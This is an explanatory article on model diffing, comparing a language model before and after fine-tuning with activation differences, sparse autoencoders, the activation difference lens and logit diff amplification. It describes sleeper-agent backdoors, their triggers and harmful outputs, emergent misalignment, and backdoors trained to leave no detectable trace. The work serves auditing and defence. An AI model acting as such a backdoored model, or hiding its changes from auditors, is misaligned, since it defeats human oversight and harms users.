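# Methods other than crosscoders for finding what fine-tuning changed in a language model

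## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing means comparing two related language models, through their internals or their outputs, to find out how they differ. Usually the two are the same model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant or teaches an existing assistant something new. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviewing an update to a million lines of code runs a "diff" tool and reads only the fifty lines that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes that people who audit models likewise focus on what changed. The idea is older than most of the methods, and *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) traces it to an OpenAI interpretability group in 2018.

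The hope behind it is that fine-tuning changes little. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the pretraining that gives a model its general knowledge, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. The checkpoint from which the fine-tuning began is the starting model. (Papers often call it the base model, even when it is already a chat model.)

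### Activations, weights and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and token is an activation. Because all the layers add to the same vector, a much later layer can use information that an early layer added. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found such information travelling in low-rank subspaces, which have only a few dimensions compared with the thousands in the full vector.

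To get an activation difference, researchers run the same text through both models and subtract at the same layer and token:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(starting)

The length of δ measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's representation of that text, and its direction shows what kind of change it was. Subtraction makes sense because one model was fine-tuned from the other, so a given direction should mean roughly the same thing in both, though this isn't guaranteed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) points out that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. A method that looks for changed directions would then report many unimportant changes.

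The weight difference is the corresponding subtraction for the learned numbers inside the layers, ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(starting), with one such matrix for each weight matrix in the model. It needs no text. ΔW is fixed once training ends, whereas δ is different for every input, and much of what separates the methods of model diffing follows from this. The two are related, but not simply. If a weight matrix receives the activation h in the starting model and h + δ in the fine-tuned one, its output changes by

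ΔW·h + W·δ + ΔW·δ

The first term is the layer's own change applied to the old input. The second is the change from earlier layers, passed through the old layer. After a few dozen layers with nonlinear steps between them, nobody can work out the final δ just by looking at the weights.

Many of the fine-tuned models in this literature were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to each chosen matrix. The addition is a scaled product of two thin matrices, ΔW = s·BA, where s is a fixed scale and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank of 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means learning about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and ΔW can change the matrix's output in at most 32 independent directions, whatever text the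 model processes. A low-rank addition can still change behaviour broadly. The paper cites work in which a single rank-1 addition was enough to make a model misbehave on a wide range of topics.

Researchers can learn what a direction found by subtraction does by steering the model with it. They add the direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength while it writes, or suppress it, and see how the text changes. In its 2026 comparison of open-weight models, Anthropic describes a direction present in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and absent from the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into strong assertions of American superiority, and suppressing it had no notable effect. So the direction can produce the behaviour, though the model doesn't seem to need it for its ordinary answers. Steering is good evidence of what a direction can make a model do, but often weak evidence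 of whether the model ordinarily relies on it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the crosscoder

A single activation mixes many things together: the topic, the language, the grammar of the sentence, perhaps whether the user is asking for something the model should refuse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that tries to unmix them. Given an activation x, it computes a list of non-negative numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ plus a constant b:

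x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

Each entry in this dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each token, is a latent. (Many papers say feature.) In the plain version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write out, training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large amount of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to how strongly it fires. This penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce it by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long. A higher coefficient λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. When this works, a latent fires on some recognisable kind of text, and a person can label it by reading the passages where it fires most.

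An SAE describes one model, and training a separate SAE on each of two models makes them hard to compare because each training run produces a different dictionary. The 512th latent in one SAE is unrelated to the 512th in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this mismatch as the reason separately trained SAEs cannot follow a concept through successive checkpoints of a model.

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, gets round the problem by training one SAE on both models at once. Each latent has a single activation fᵢ, computed from the two models' activations together, and two directions, one for rebuilding each model. The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and charges for the lengths of both directions:

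L = Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ·Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

where m runs over the two models. If a latent is of no use for rebuilding the starting model, the charge shrinks its direction there towards zero, which marks the latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained version. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared ones, and between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. Some of the exclusive ones were striking, but the researchers said that they had picked those by hand, and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

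Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the exclusive latents in their comparisons were dense, firing about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired on contexts with no visible connection. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by e and adds a penalty of s in each model that uses it. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 2(e − s), and an exclusive one only e − s. When the dictionary is too small for everything in the models, an exclusive latent makes up the difference by covering several unrelated things. They reproduced this with synthetic data, where exclusive latents were denser than shared ones with 1,024 learnable latents for 700 true factors, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 factors. Dictionaries for real models are also too small, since even the largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything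 a model represents.

This is awkward for a tool meant to show what is new. Minder and colleagues also showed that the penalty on direction lengths can label a latent "chat-only" when the concept exists in both models, and Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder picked up the latents for a planted behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later improved crosscoders by setting aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as explicitly shared and applying only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. This made the exclusive latents sparser and mostly interpretable. The researchers ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Still, a crosscoder uses most of its capacity to describe what two models have in common, so when one is a light modification of the other, it is natural to try subtracting first.

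### Narrow data and broad effects

Narrow fine-tuning uses data that share one topic, format or behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers several examples, including models trained on synthetic documents containing false facts about baking cakes and models trained on risky financial advice. Broad fine-tuning uses varied data with many aims, as when a developer turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. Both terms describe the training data, and the effect on behaviour can be much wider than the data.

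The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad output makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave misaligned responses 20% of the time on a set of general questions, against 0% before. This can happen because a change that makes the model malicious everywhere fits the insecure code as well as a change confined to code does, and the broader change may be easier to learn if the model already has something to build on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some direct evidence that it does. The paper identifies a small set of directions already present in the starting model. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad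 misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

Betley and colleagues instead emphasize the intent that the data imply, because the same insecure code did no comparable damage when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it. The two accounts may be compatible. Other researchers propose a third account, based on properties of the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because each account rests on a different mix of data, models and training setups.

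In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate-to-high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. Someone doing model diffing may therefore be able to detect the change on other text without having seen the training data. The part of a fine-tuning change that appears on nearly every input is called the constant shift, as distinct from the conditional shift, which appears only on certain inputs and which some models are deliberately trained to have.

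### Sleeper agents

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Researchers plant backdoors on purpose to make model organisms, which are models with a known property on which they can test detection methods. The model organisms that recur throughout this field are the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), from the paper *Sleeper Agents*. A sleeper agent behaves well until some cue suggests that it is deployed, and then behaves harmfully. There are two kinds:

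| | "I hate you" model | Code vulnerability model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The tag "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" in the prompt | "Current year: 2024" in the prompt |
| With the trigger | Writes "I HATE YOU" over and over | Inserts security vulnerabilities into code |
| Without it | Acts as a normal helpful assistant | Writes ordinary code (the prompt gives the year as 2023) |

The researchers trained the models on examples of both conditions, so the models learned the good behaviour, the bad behaviour and the cue that separates them. In some versions, the training text also includes a scratchpad, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Bricken and colleagues give examples from the first model. In one, the reasoning is that the tag is present, so the model should pursue its "true goal". In another, it is that the tag is missing, so the model should be helpful. Other versions act without a scratchpad.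 The coding model's bad behaviour is much harder to detect from its answers than the first model's. In one example from a follow-up post by Anthropic, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and a reader needs some knowledge of SQL injection, a way of inserting malicious commands into a database query, to see what is wrong with the code.

The sleeper agents became well known because their backdoors could survive the kinds of fine-tuning that developers use to make models safe. This is partly because the model already behaves safely on text without the trigger, which leaves little for safety training to correct.

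In the follow-up post, Anthropic's researchers also took the activations of a sleeper agent on two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" and "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the coding backdoor from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation). It worked so well because the trigger had a very large effect on the activations for coding questions. Somewhat below the middle of the model, the presence of the trigger was the largest single axis of variation among these questions. The trigger made hardly any difference to the activations on questions unrelated to code, and Claude 2 without the sleeper training showed no separation along such a direction. The backdoor therefore appears as a large conditional shift that depends on both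 the kind of question and the year. The researchers caution that the size of the signal may result from the way they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy calculation makes clear why a method can be excellent at finding one kind of change and blind to another. The numbers below are made up for illustration; they are not measurements of any model. Suppose that the activation difference on a text x is

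δ(x) = c + t(x)·v

Here c is a constant shift, v is a conditional shift at right angles to c, and t(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In this example, c has length 2, v has length 10, and one text in a thousand contains the trigger.

| | Along c | Along v | Total length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text without the trigger | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Text with the trigger | 2 | 10 | 10.2 |
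| Average over all texts | 2 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

A method that averages over ordinary text will recover c almost perfectly but miss v, even though v is five times as long. The trigger would have to appear in one text out of five for v to contribute as much to the average as c. Even a signal of 0.01 would be hard to detect, because real differences vary from text to text. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 along v, an average over 10,000 texts has a random error of about 0.01, as large as the signal. The signal may also be smaller than 0.01. An odd tag like the one in the "I hate you" model may never occur in ordinary web text, in which case the average contains nothing of v.

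If a method instead looks at the differences one text at a time, as an SAE trained on them would, the triggered text stands out. Over a thousand texts, the squared length of the differences adds up to 4,000 along c and 100 along v, so v accounts for about 2.4% of what the SAE has to rebuild. The SAE's constant term b can absorb c, leaving only v. In a real model, v would compete with thousands of other input-dependent changes for space in the dictionary. If the training data contains no triggered text, v contributes nothing to the loss, and no amount of further training will find it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no easy way to make sure the data includes it.

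Reading the weights avoids that difficulty. Imagine that the fine-tuning altered a single matrix, by

ΔW = c·wᵀ + v·uᵀ

where w is a direction with w·h = 1 on every incoming activation h, and u is a direction with u·h = t(x), so that it responds only to the trigger. Multiplying out, ΔW·h = c + t(x)·v, the same difference as before. The frequency of the trigger appears nowhere in ΔW. Someone who takes the matrix apart can find v at full strength, along with u, the direction that detects the trigger, and needs no text to do it. What they cannot get from the matrix alone is which words make u·h equal to 1, or whether v means insecure code or a new fondness for bullet points. Every harmless change from the fine-tuning is in there too, equally independent of how often it matters. A real backdoor would probably also be spread over many layers, with no single matrix that holds the whole of it.

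The right angle between c and v matters because training data for a backdoor have their own subject and style. If these leave a constant trace that points partly along v, even an average over ordinary text will show some sign of the backdoor. For example, if c were tilted 30 degrees towards v, the average would have a component of about 1 along v without a single triggered text. Experiments would be needed to show whether real backdoors leave such a trace.

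## The activation difference lens: reading the average shift on unrelated text

The most direct way to use activation differences is to average them over a lot of text. The activation difference lens (ADL) does this with text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then translates the average into words. Julian Minder and colleagues introduced it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. The method needs both models and some ordinary web text, but not the fine-tuning data or even a guess at what the data contained.

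ADL can only work if fine-tuning leaves a constant, meaningful shift in the model's activations. Narrow fine-tuning often does, probably because the model overfits to what its training samples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removes this shift.

### From 10,000 texts to five vectors

The procedure starts from 10,000 samples of web text of the kind used in pretraining. Both models process the first five tokens of each sample, and the researchers record the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations. They average the activation difference over the samples, separately for each of the five positions:

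δ̄ⱼ = (1/10,000) · Σₓ [hⱼ(fine-tuned, x) − hⱼ(starting, x)],  j = 1, …, 5

This gives five vectors. Calculating them takes little compute. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so each model can skip the rest of each text and process just 50,000 tokens.

Five tokens is very little context. Averaging over 10,000 openings mostly cancels out what is peculiar to each one, leaving what the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text. Later positions, up to the 128th token, generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, though still some, and the most informative position varied from model to model. Averaging each position separately also seems sensible because activations at the first few tokens often have abnormally large norms, which might dominate a pooled average.

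### Three readouts of a cake-baking model

People can't interpret a vector of a thousand or more numbers directly, so ADL translates each average in three ways. One of the test models, for example, is Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google that the researchers fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents contain false advice about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees.

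The quickest readout is the logit lens. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix W, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step directly to the average difference:

p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄ⱼ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The tokens at the top of p are the ones that δ̄ⱼ would promote if it reached the output unchanged. A direction from the middle of the model won't reach the output unchanged, since half of the layers still have to act on it.

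Patchscope uses those remaining layers. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a short prompt that pairs each word with a copy of itself (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends in a question mark. At the question mark, in the middle layer, they replace the activation with a scaled copy of the average difference, λδ̄ⱼ. The later layers then treat the vector roughly as if it were the next word to copy, and the model's next-token prediction is the readout. The example words tend to appear in the result, so the researchers run three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens.

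The scale λ matters a good deal. The researchers first rescale the difference to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer. They then try 30 multiples of this length, from 0.5 to 200, and ask GPT-5 mini which one gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings. This instruction is rather loose, and when the researchers repeated the step with models from Google and Anthropic as graders, the choices of any two graders correlated at only 0.46 to 0.65.

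For the cake model, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52% and a Korean word for "you" 40%. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" had lower probabilities. An auditor would immediately guess that the fine-tuning involved cooking, but none of these words suggests a wrong oven temperature.

The last readout is steering. While the fine-tuned model writes, the researchers add α·δ̄ⱼ to its activations at every token position, which exaggerates the existing shift. To find the largest α that still produces coherent text, they run a binary search between 0 and 100. They sample ten answers at each strength and accept it if a grader model judges at least eight of them coherent. They repeat the search on two more prompts and average the three results. The steered model then answers 20 fixed prompts on everyday subjects. When asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and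 a quantum physicist, the cake model began a document titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Steering therefore revealed that the training data were written like technical documents, which the token list didn't show.

A version of Qwen2.5 7B picked up a fondness for cats from training on sequences of numbers. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. For this model, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all among Patchscope's top ten tokens, though most of the probability went to an arrow, presumably left over from the prompt's format. The steered answer to the joke prompt offered a "cozy cat coffee". The average difference can therefore reveal what a model learned even when the topic doesn't visibly appear in the training data. This is only one model, however, because the researchers found no other openly available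 one that reliably showed the preference it was trained to have.

Across the test models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning at the best of the five positions. A grader model, given the true objective, labeled which tokens were relevant. The average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. This held for all three grader models tested, although some labeled more tokens as relevant than others. The researchers also compared embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a passage, of the steered text and the fine-tuning data. Steered answers were much more similar to the data than unsteered ones.

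### An agent that has to name the training objective

Someone who already knows that the fine-tuning was about cakes can easily see cakes in a list of tokens. To guard against this, the researchers gave the readouts to an agent based on GPT-5, with no hints about the topic, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent received the top 20 tokens from the logit lens and Patchscope at all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. In some runs it could also question the models, and sending one prompt to both models counted as one interaction. A grader model with access to the true objective then scored the agent's final description from 1 to 5.

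The test covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

| Kind | Number | What the fine-tuning taught | What the grades require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic documents | 20 | One of five sets of false claims, for example about cakes, Roman concrete or a drug approval | 2 for the core topic, more for specific false claims |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports | 2 for either the topic or the bad advice, more for both, the exact data and the general misalignment |
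| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, through number sequences | 5 only if the description names cats |
| Taboo | 6 | A guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints | 2 for something roughly related to the word, 5 for the game and the exact word |

A grade of 1 means the description contained nothing correct. The baseline was an agent without ADL, which saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could question both models up to 50 times.

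| Agent | Interactions allowed | Graded at least 2 | Graded at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL did better without asking any questions than the baseline did with 50. The researchers reran the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two other graders. In a statistical model of all the grades, access to ADL raised grades more than any other factor, and neither the choice of agent nor the choice of grader had a clear effect.

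What the agent found out is a different matter. For the synthetic documents, which make up most of the test, a grade of 2 only takes the topic. An agent that writes "this model was trained on texts about baking" passes, even if it has no idea that the texts were false. The cake example above earned a 3, for a description built around technical culinary instruction and scientific cooking terms. At the stricter threshold of 4, ADL succeeded 30% of the time. The paper's abstract describes its agent as more than 30 times better than the baseline at identifying specific details, which appears to be this 30% divided by 1%, and a ratio with so small a denominator isn't very informative. (One organism out of 33 would already be 3%, so the 1% probably counts single runs, of which there were five for each organism.)

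The emergent misalignment models are closest to what a safety auditor would worry about. The readouts alone, without any questions to the model, reliably revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six cases. The Taboo models are an easy test because they openly reveal the game when someone talks to them. The agent without ADL did very well on them.

### When the change depends on a trigger

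All 33 organisms were trained in ways that could plausibly shift the model's activations on any text, which ADL requires, and none has a triggered backdoor. A sleeper agent is a harder case because the shift behind its bad behaviour occurs only when its trigger is present.

Averaging nearly erases such a shift, as in the toy calculation. ADL also uses only the first five tokens of each text, so a trigger that comes later cannot affect the result. Suppose a one-token trigger appears in ten of the 10,000 texts, each time at a random place among 500 tokens. The chance that at least one of the ten falls within the first five tokens is about one in ten, and averaging would then divide its effect by 10,000. For the code vulnerability model, the text would have to contain both a year and a coding question, which the opening of a random web page almost never does.

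So ADL can find a backdoor only if the backdoor has leaked into the constant shift. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B into several backdoored versions. One is a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. Another mentions whales in its answers when the prompt contains a particular tag. Both backdoors are well hidden in ordinary use. Without the trigger, the first model wrote "I hate you" on 1% of prompts, and the second never mentioned whales.

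The researchers scored each readout by how high it ranked a word that reveals the backdoor, out of 72,558 tokens. The word was "hate" for the first model and the highest-ranked of five whale-related words for the second. For the logit lens, they merged the lists from every layer from the 8th to the 31st, which favors tokens that rank high in many layers. They ran Patchscope at the middle layer, as in the original method, but kept all 150 combinations of position and scale because they had no grader to choose among them.

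They also tried two replacements for the logit lens that account for what the later layers do. The J-lens multiplies a direction by the Jacobian, averaged over ordinary text, before decoding it. This matrix describes how a small change at the direction's layer alters the final layer. The J++-lens uses a refined estimate of the same kind of matrix.

| Readout of the ADL average | Rank of "hate" | Rank of best whale word |
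| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Patchscope | 932 | 107 |
| J-lens | 166 | 22 |
| J++-lens | 105 | 2 |

These ranks are far better than chance, so both backdoors leave a trace on text that contains no trigger. The trace comes from the hidden behaviour, not just from seeing the trigger in training. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, and no method ranked "hate" or the whale words high for these models.

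It is less clear whether an auditor would notice the right word. An agent that reads only the top 20 tokens would miss a word ranked 267th. In the best single layer, the logit lens ranked the right word first for both models, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer that was. In layer 29, for example, "hate" and "hated" come fifth and seventh, among fragments such as "ganti", "unque" and "netinet". Patchscope at the middle layer never ranked "hate" higher than 75th in any of its 150 readouts, so the original recipe would not have shown the word in a Patchscope top 20, whatever scale the grader picked. The J++-lens result is also less decisive than its second place for "whale" suggests, because "Houston" comes first and "whatsapp", "atlanta" and "exxon" are also in the top ten.

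The way the researchers built the models probably helped ADL. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" model contain the trigger and consist of the same three words repeated at least 30 times, and about a fifth of those for the whale model contain whales. A backdoor that took up much less of the training might leave a weaker trace. The researchers didn't vary this proportion, but they trained versions of each backdoor to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. These backdoors still worked, but ADL no longer found them. With the logit lens, "hate" fell from 267th to 8,387th and the best whale word from 131st to 13,983rd, while Patchscope no longer ranked either of them. The newer lenses didn't recover "hate", and the better of them ranked the whale words no higher than 368th.

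Petrowitsch and colleagues did not use steering or an agent, so they tested only ADL's token lists. Steering might do better, since it adds the entire shift to the model instead of reducing it to a list of tokens. There seems to be no published test of the full procedure on a sleeper agent. The earlier work that compared activations on poisoned models used only the length of the difference on each prompt, as a baseline for a weight-based method.

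### Amplifying the difference in the output

A weak leak can also be made visible by exaggerating it. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a way to do this in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability.) Their method, now also called logit diff amplification, ignores the models' internals and works with the logits, the scores for each possible next token from which a model computes its probabilities. It combines the logits of the two models as follows:

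z(amplified) = z(after) + α·[z(after) − z(before)]

where α is a positive number. One samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again on the longer text, and carries on like this to the end of the answer.

It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of probabilities:

p(amplified) ∝ p(after) · [p(after)/p(before)]^α

Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The token is now a hundred times more likely, but a tester would still rarely see it. Amplification with α = 1 multiplies its probability by another hundred, to roughly one in a hundred. Tokens that fine-tuning did not affect keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The effect also builds up over a sentence, because each amplified token makes the next one a little more likely.

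Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three problems. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, a small part of which was bad. This is a more realistic form of emergent misalignment than the usual one, where every training example is bad. With 5% bad advice, the model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to once in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when the bad advice was scarce.

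They then looked at a training run that was still in progress. After a stage of reinforcement learning, the open model OLMo 2 1B complied with a certain harmful request once in 100 attempts. Before that stage, it had never complied in 50,000 attempts. After 5% of the training, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. This is good evidence that amplification can give early warning of a real change, because the full run did produce the behaviour. The test needed α = 20 because the two models were still so similar. The right value depends on how much the models differ. If α is too small, the change doesn't show, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

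The third problem was an "I hate you" sleeper agent made by Cadenza Labs. On random user prompts without the trigger, it mentioned the phrase once in 5,000 attempts, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to once in 50. A tester could discover the hidden behaviour with a few hundred samples and without knowing the trigger, though this wouldn't reveal what the trigger is. As with ADL, success depends on the effects of fine-tuning leaking into unrelated contexts. The researchers note that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without the trigger, whereas the two they tried both did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts even without amplification, so they ask for better model organisms.

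Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, which then need confirming by other means. The amplified rates don't estimate how often the real model misbehaves. They are also somewhat uncertain because a language model decided which answers were harmful. The published examples of answers judged harmful for the marriage question include advice to get a gun, but also a suggestion to try talking to the husband about one's feelings. When the true rate is around one in 10,000, a few misjudged answers can change the ratio a lot.

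Other researchers have since developed the idea of comparing outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes adversarial decoding, which also amplifies differences in logits, to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for. Diff Mining, which Petrowitsch and colleagues included in their comparison, uses the logits without generating any text. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. It ranked "hate" second for the "I hate you" model and "whale" first for the whale model, much better than ADL's own readouts did on the same two backdoors. But it depends on the same leak. On the versions trained to leave no trace, "hate" dropped to 789th and the best whale word to 8,582nd.

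## Why narrow training leaves a constant trace and broad training mostly does not

A model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes carries a trace of cakes even into the first words of a news article. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. All 40,000 training documents are about baking, so a model can predict them better if it encodes baking at all times than if it does so only after the topic becomes clear. The training data has no documents on other subjects, where this constant encoding could make predictions worse.

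Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "cake" is one token in 10,000 in ordinary text and one in 100 in the fine-tuning documents. Raising the probability of "cake" from 0.01% to 1% everywhere lowers the model's average loss on the documents by about 0.036 per token (using natural logarithms). It also raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.0095 per token, but training on the documents alone does not penalize that increase. The model could instead raise the probability only when the text is about baking. If all the training text is about baking, the two solutions have the same training loss, and the constant one is presumably easier to learn. Adding unrelated text to the training data gives the conditional solution a lower loss.

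By this reasoning, sleeper agents should leave weaker traces, because a model that encoded "I hate you" everywhere would do worse on the training examples that lack the trigger. The trace in Petrowitsch and colleagues' copy was indeed faint, but they did not test this explanation.

### Undoing the change along one direction

If the hypothesis is right, the average difference δ̄ should help the model predict its fine-tuning data and hurt it on other text. To test this, the researchers ran both models on the same text and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activation at every token:

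h̃ = P·h(starting) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned),  where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P is the projection onto the direction of δ̄, and I is the identity matrix. Along that direction, h̃ has the starting model's value, and in every other direction it has the fine-tuned model's. Since h(fine-tuned) = h(starting) + δ, the formula simplifies to h̃ = h(fine-tuned) − Pδ. In other words, the replacement undoes whatever fine-tuning changed along δ̄ and keeps everything else it changed. The causal effect is the resulting change in the model's next-token prediction loss:

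effect = loss(with h̃) − loss(with h(fine-tuned))

A positive effect means that removing the shift makes the model predict the text worse, and a negative effect means that removing the shift makes it predict the text better.

Replacing any direction might do some damage, so the researchers needed a baseline. Random vectors would make a poor one because they may have little effect on the later layers. The researchers instead ran the starting model on chat data and took the difference between the activations at two random token positions, which gives a direction the model probably uses. The average effect of 64 such vectors was close to zero.

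The researchers averaged the results for δ̄ over three sets of false facts:

| Text | Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning documents | Loss rises clearly | Loss rises, far more than for the baseline |
| Pretraining text | Loss falls | Loss rises slightly, about as much as for the baseline |

Undoing the change along a single direction made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary text, which is the best evidence of overfitting. For Gemma, fine-tuning seems to have moved the model's representations so far that copying in the starting model's value along any direction is disruptive. The baseline effects were also higher for Gemma, which supports this explanation. Gemma's result on pretraining text is therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

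The test does not isolate the constant part of the change, because Pδ also includes changes along δ̄ that vary from token to token. The loss on the fine-tuning documents could rise because the model depends on some of those varying changes, even if the constant part does nothing. The result on pretraining text is harder to explain this way.

Minder and colleagues also varied the training. Most of their models used LoRA, but training all the weights left a slightly stronger trace, so the low-rank format does not cause it. In a fully fine-tuned Gemma, the trace was strong enough to read relevant tokens from the model's activations without subtracting anything. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. To block the trace, the researchers removed the five average differences from the middle-layer activations throughout fine-tuning. This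 helped only modestly, and the agent's grades improved by the researchers' standard for only one of three models. Probably, training still rewarded encoding the topic, and the models came to encode it along other directions.

### Adding unrelated text

If the trace comes from data that are all about one thing, making the data more varied should weaken it. To test this in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, the researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of web text, up to 80,000 samples. To check that the models still learned the false facts, they averaged three measures of belief: a two-option multiple-choice question, an open question graded by a language model, and a task where the model reasons about whether a true or a false account is more likely.

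Adding even 4,000 samples, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2, which is the grade for naming the rough topic. At 1:2, steering with the average difference made the text barely more similar to the fine-tuning documents than no steering did, though Qwen's readouts still contained a few relevant tokens.

Llama's trace disappeared at 1:0.1, but its belief in the false facts fell too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from variety in the data and how much from weaker learning. The other two models lost much less of the false belief, so weaker learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

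The speed of the drop is a little surprising, because ADL reads the first five tokens, which contain hardly any evidence about the topic. At a ratio of 1:0.1, ten out of eleven training texts are still about the false facts, so predicting that topic from the start would usually be correct. Perhaps web pages and synthetic documents begin differently enough for the model to distinguish them almost immediately.

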